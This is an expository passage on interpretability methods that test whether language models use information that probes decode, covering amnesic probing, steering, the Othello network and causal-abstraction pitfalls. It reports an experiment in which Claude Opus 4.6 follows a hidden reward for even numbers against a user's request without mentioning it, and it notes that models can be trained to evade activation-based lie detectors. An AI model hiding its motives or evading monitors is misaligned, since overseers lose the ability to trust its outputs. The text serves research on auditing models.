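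The activations had a much larger advantage when a model lied confidently. In a separate experiment, Dingeto compared Gemma's lies with its honest answers to the same questions. As Gemma's confidence in its lies increased, the AUC of a detector based on output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of a detector based on activations stayed near 0.95. The experiment tested one model that was instructed to lie, but auditors would most want a decoder in cases like this. However, a model can be trained to evade a detector based on activations.

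## Testing whether the model uses what the decoder reads

Even if a decoder recovers information that a model's outputs leave out, the model may never use it. To find out, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Why information can be idle

Training rewards a network for good outputs and usually doesn't penalise it for keeping information it doesn't need. Suppose a model's final activation is (x, y), where y records the tense of a sentence, and the model answers YES whenever x is positive. A probe can read the tense perfectly from y, but changing y never changes the answer.

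Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on a random sample of the same size, with mixed tenses. They repeated this for two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. They then trained probes to read each property from the networks' activations. The results below are for a network that averages its activations over a sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

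| Property | Probe accuracy if the property never varied in training | If it did vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random representations instead, a tense probe's accuracy on a network trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant in training made little difference to the probe's accuracy.

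The comparison networks may not have needed tense much either, so the similar scores don't show that the usefulness of information to a network has no effect on whether the network encodes it. But the other networks encoded tense even though it couldn't help them, which shows that a network may not use what a probe can read.

In a simpler experiment, a network compared the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less information about it.

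### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did. They trained a linear probe for the property, then deleted each activation's component along the probe's direction. If the direction is (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). They then trained a new probe on what was left, since other directions might still carry the property, and repeated the process until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

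They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words in a text. In their main experiment, BERT could see each word it had to predict, and it predicted about 94% of them correctly. Deleting anything from an activation might make the predictions worse, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing random directions | Words right after removing the property |
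|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

BERT's predictions depended on parts of speech. When it had to guess hidden words, removing this information changed its prediction from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". A probe could read phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered to BERT's predictions.

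The figures for grammatical relations are weak evidence about whether BERT uses them, because removing information about these relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in its activations, and deleting that many random directions was nearly as harmful.

A model may use information in one setting or layer that it doesn't use in another. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, and when they applied it to earlier layers, later layers sometimes recovered the removed information.

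The method can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, a 2025 comparison of removal methods, found that removing random directions did more damage than the original method did in two of three cases. This didn't happen with two newer methods, which remove the property more precisely.

### Steering and replacement

Removing a property can show that a model needs it, but changing it to a particular value, such as from plural to singular, allows a more exact prediction. One way to do this is steering:

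1. Run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer, and take the activation *h* at a chosen token.
2. Add a multiple of the direction *w* that the decoder found, so that h′ = h + αw. The number α sets the strength.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers from h′, and record its output.
4. Repeat this without the change, and with control directions of the same length.

Another way to test this is to replace an activation with one from a different prompt. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the activation at "France", and use it to replace the activation at "Norway" in "The capital of Norway is". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Oslo", something in the saved activation determines the answer. But that activation contains everything the model has computed about France so far, so the test doesn't show which part of it changed the answer.

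To test one property, the researcher can replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction *u* of length 1:

h′ = h + (s · u − h · u)u,

where *s* is the saved activation. If u = (1, 0), h = (2, 5) and s = (7, 1), the result is (7, 5). The first number comes from the saved activation and the second stays the same.

### The Othello network

A small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello shows how informative such edits can be. In Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its top prediction was a legal move 99.99%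 of the time.

Memorised games don't explain this. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on the full range of games rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes were right about 98% of the time on the best layer, compared with about 74% on an untrained network. Linear probes never reached 80%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes did worse because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The same black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6%.

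To see what an edit should do, imagine three squares in a row:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Can I play on square 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | mine | yours | empty | yes |
| After the edit | mine | mine | empty | no, unless another line allows it |

The researchers changed one square in the network's internal board without changing the list of moves. If the edited board had, for example, ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed. Measured against the edited board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

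These edits adjusted activations gradually until a nonlinear probe decoded the new board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

This is very good evidence that the network uses its internal board. The researchers found the directions by decoding the board, without looking for directions that changed the moves. The rules determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. These moves are on different squares from the edited disc, so the edit can't have worked just by making the edited square a more likely move. The impossible boards also rule out recall of a similar position from training.

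### Later findings about the Othello network

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual two-step account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has shortcuts for nearly full boards. They found that from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, and that this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the representation and the shortcuts.

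The network also seems to work out the board from many local rules. In one, if a player has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a single neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". That neuron doesn't apply the rule elsewhere on the board, and the rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers correct it when it is. So a network can use an accurate representation of the board without having learned the rules in the compact form a person would use.

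The training data matters too. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe work by Vafa and others on a version of the network trained on championship games instead of random ones. When two different sequences of moves led to the same board, this network accepted a next move after one and rejected it after the other. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The network trained on random games treated identical boards alike. Cao and colleagues found that it generally gave illegal moves little probability, though the probability rose to 7.1% by move 58.

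Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, the second game removed enclosed discs from the board instead of changing their colour. Edits to the second game's board worked nearly as well with a probe trained on the standard game as with the second game's own probe, even though the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. This suggests that the games share a representation. It also means that a successful edit doesn't show that a probe has found the exact direction the network uses, because a roughly right direction can work too. Chawla and colleagues note that they steered all eight layers at once, which may be more than needed.

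### Steering towards a recognised answer

There are no rules for what a language model should do if it believes an answer is correct, so researchers have to rely more on control directions. Dingeto tested whether models use the direction that distinguishes the answer they recognise as correct from the wrong options. He took multiple-choice questions that a Gemma model could answer and added this direction to the activations of one wrong option.

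| Direction added to the wrong option | Gemma chose that option |
|---|---|
| Recognition direction | 18.9% |
| 150 random directions, on average | 0.5% |
| Output direction for the option's letter | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 12.6% to 27.4%. Stronger steering had a larger effect. In a second model, phi-4, the rate was 12.2%.

The random directions show that disturbing the activations isn't enough to change the answer. The output direction, which raises the score of the option's letter (the token "B" for option B), tests whether the effect comes from a general push towards that letter. Adding it did nothing, and it was almost at right angles to the recognition direction.

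But the output direction may have failed because of where Dingeto added it. The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, and the effect of adding a direction for "B" in the middle of the list of options may not reach that point. The recognition direction might also represent "the option to choose" instead of "the correct option", since these are the same when the model answers honestly. Telling the model to answer wrongly would distinguish these two meanings. Adding the direction to an option should then make the model avoid that option if the direction represents correctness, but still choose it more often if the direction represents the option to choose.

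Even with the recognition direction, the model resisted in more than four out of five cases. Dingeto also removed the direction, but this didn't show that the model needs it. The model may have other ways to find the correct option.

### Editing a decoded description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 by editing the descriptions that their natural language autoencoder produced. They used the reconstructor to turn both the original and the edited description into activations, and subtracted one from the other to get a difference Δ. They then added it to the model's own activation *h*:

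h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

In their first experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of the activation between the lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about equally often.

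This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, the researchers read the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

The rhyme experiment is weak evidence of a plan because the edited description contained the words the researchers hoped to see. A vector built from text about a mouse might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, even if the model had no plan for the edit to change.

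Their second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the last character of the formula's closing tag, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Steering at that one token with the difference between the edited and original versions made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and the model always answered with a number.

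Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number, so making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't turn 42 into 43. The model seems to have changed its answer by combining the edited information with the fact that the formula concerned even numbers. The result is therefore better evidence that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer.

The edit might still have worked in a simpler way. The user had asked for an odd number, so anything that weakened the effect of the formula, or made the model more cautious, would also have produced more odd numbers. A random vector is a poor control for this, and a vector from an equally negative edit on another subject, such as changing "sunny" to "stormy", would be better. Researchers could also have the user ask for any number. The model should then still prefer odd numbers if it took even ones to be penalised, but not if it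 merely ignored the formula.

The original behaviour was also fragile. Changing the size of the reward greatly affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. The result demonstrates the method well in one artificial setting, but it provides little evidence about how often the model responds to rewards in ordinary use.

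### How causal tests can mislead

**Unnatural activations.** Steering can produce an activation that no real prompt would cause, and the model's response may not reflect how the model normally works. The odd lines about mice may be an example. To reduce this risk, researchers can use weaker steering, check that the model still does unrelated tasks well, and choose activation values that occur in real prompts. Comparing the results with steering along random directions of the same length also helps, but random directions may disturb the model less than a direction along which activations normally vary a lot.

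Steering a model's activations along a direction can make it output "true" without changing what it represents as true. This is especially likely in late layers, where the activations are close to the final output scores. Suppose steering makes a model answer YES when asked whether Oslo is in Sweden. The researcher can apply the same steering and ask whether Oslo is outside Sweden. If the direction only favours YES, the model will answer YES again, but if it changed what the model represents as true about Oslo, the answer should be NO.

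**Dormant pathways.** Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that replacing part of an activation can make a property the model doesn't use look important. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every sentence, true or false, but a positive value would make later layers favour YES. The model normally answers without using either number.

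A researcher takes the activation of a false sentence, (−1, 0), and replaces its part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of a true sentence, (1, 0). The formula above gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the model moves towards YES. The edit used the difference in the first number to change the second, which activated a pathway that no real sentence activates. Replacing only the first number has no effect because later layers don't use it, and replacing only the second has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. The move towards YES therefore doesn't show that the model uses the truth value stored along that direction, although it looks as if it does.

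Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models too. They recommend splitting a direction into the part that affects the output of the next weights and the part that doesn't. If the effect disappears when researchers use only the first part, the direction probably depended on a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations most people would find sensible. A network may spread a property over several components, some of which have no effect by themselves. They also argued that the examples found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject every direction that fails the splitting test, but it doesn't remove the problem in the example above. The danger is greatest when researchers search for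 whichever direction changes the output most, because the search will favour effective dormant pathways. The danger is smaller when they find a direction by decoding and then test its effect, as in the Othello work.

A causal test can also miss a state that the model uses. The model may keep a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may recompute the original value. Li and colleagues edited several layers of the Othello network because later layers could still access the old board through the activations at earlier moves. If an edit at one layer doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

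### When any network fits any algorithm

Some researchers test a whole algorithm instead of one property. They propose that a network follows certain steps, map its activations to the variables in those steps, and change the activations for one variable. If the proposal is right, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when that variable changes. Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of match causal abstraction.

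The mapping is usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if it can be any function, almost any network can pass as running almost any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, that the remaining layers can still produce every possible output, and that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm.

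If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from its activation and look up the values of the algorithm's variables. When the researcher changes a variable, the mapping computes the algorithm's new answer and selects an activation that makes the model produce it. The mapping, rather than the model, carries out the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can compute the answer it is supposed to read.

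The proof shows only that such mappings exist, and researchers might not find them in practice. But Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights, which couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The mappings still matched the behaviour of the algorithm proposed for this task 100% of the time.

This doesn't undermine the Othello result, because adding one fixed direction per square leaves hardly any room for the mapping to act as a lookup table. But how much a causal test shows depends on the limits placed on its mapping. Researchers should state those limits, run the same procedure on a random network, and test the edits on inputs they didn't use to build the mapping.

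### From use to belief

A successful edit with good controls shows that a state influences the model's output, but many states do this without being beliefs. A state for grammatical number affects which verb form comes next, and a state for politeness affects the model's tone. Even steering that reliably changes a model's answers to true-or-false questions, as Mendozza and Søgaard's did, might work by changing a state that represents what the model will say rather than what it believes.

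Beliefs should have a more distinctive pattern of effects. Suppose a decoder reads from a model's activations that a bridge is open, and a researcher edits that state to "closed". The predictions differ depending on what the state is:

| Task after the edit | If the model now believes the bridge is closed | If "closed" is just a likelier word |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the bridge is open | says it is closed | says it is closed |
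| Plan a drive across the river | chooses another route | keeps the same route |
| Estimate demand for the ferry | gives a higher estimate | gives the same estimate |
| Lie about whether the bridge is open | says it is open | says it is closed |
| Say whether the museum is open | gives the same answer as before | says it is closed more often |

The first task can't distinguish the two explanations. Planning and estimating are more informative because the model has to combine the edited state with other knowledge, and the words it should produce don't appear in the edit. The instruction to lie is useful because a belief should then have the opposite effect on what the model says. The question about the museum checks that the edit hasn't changed everything.

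A model might pass all five if it only supposed, for the sake of a story, that the bridge was closed. To test for this, the researcher could add that an engineer has just reopened the bridge, or say that the story is over and someone needs real directions. A belief that the bridge is closed should change when the model is told it has reopened, but remain when the story ends.
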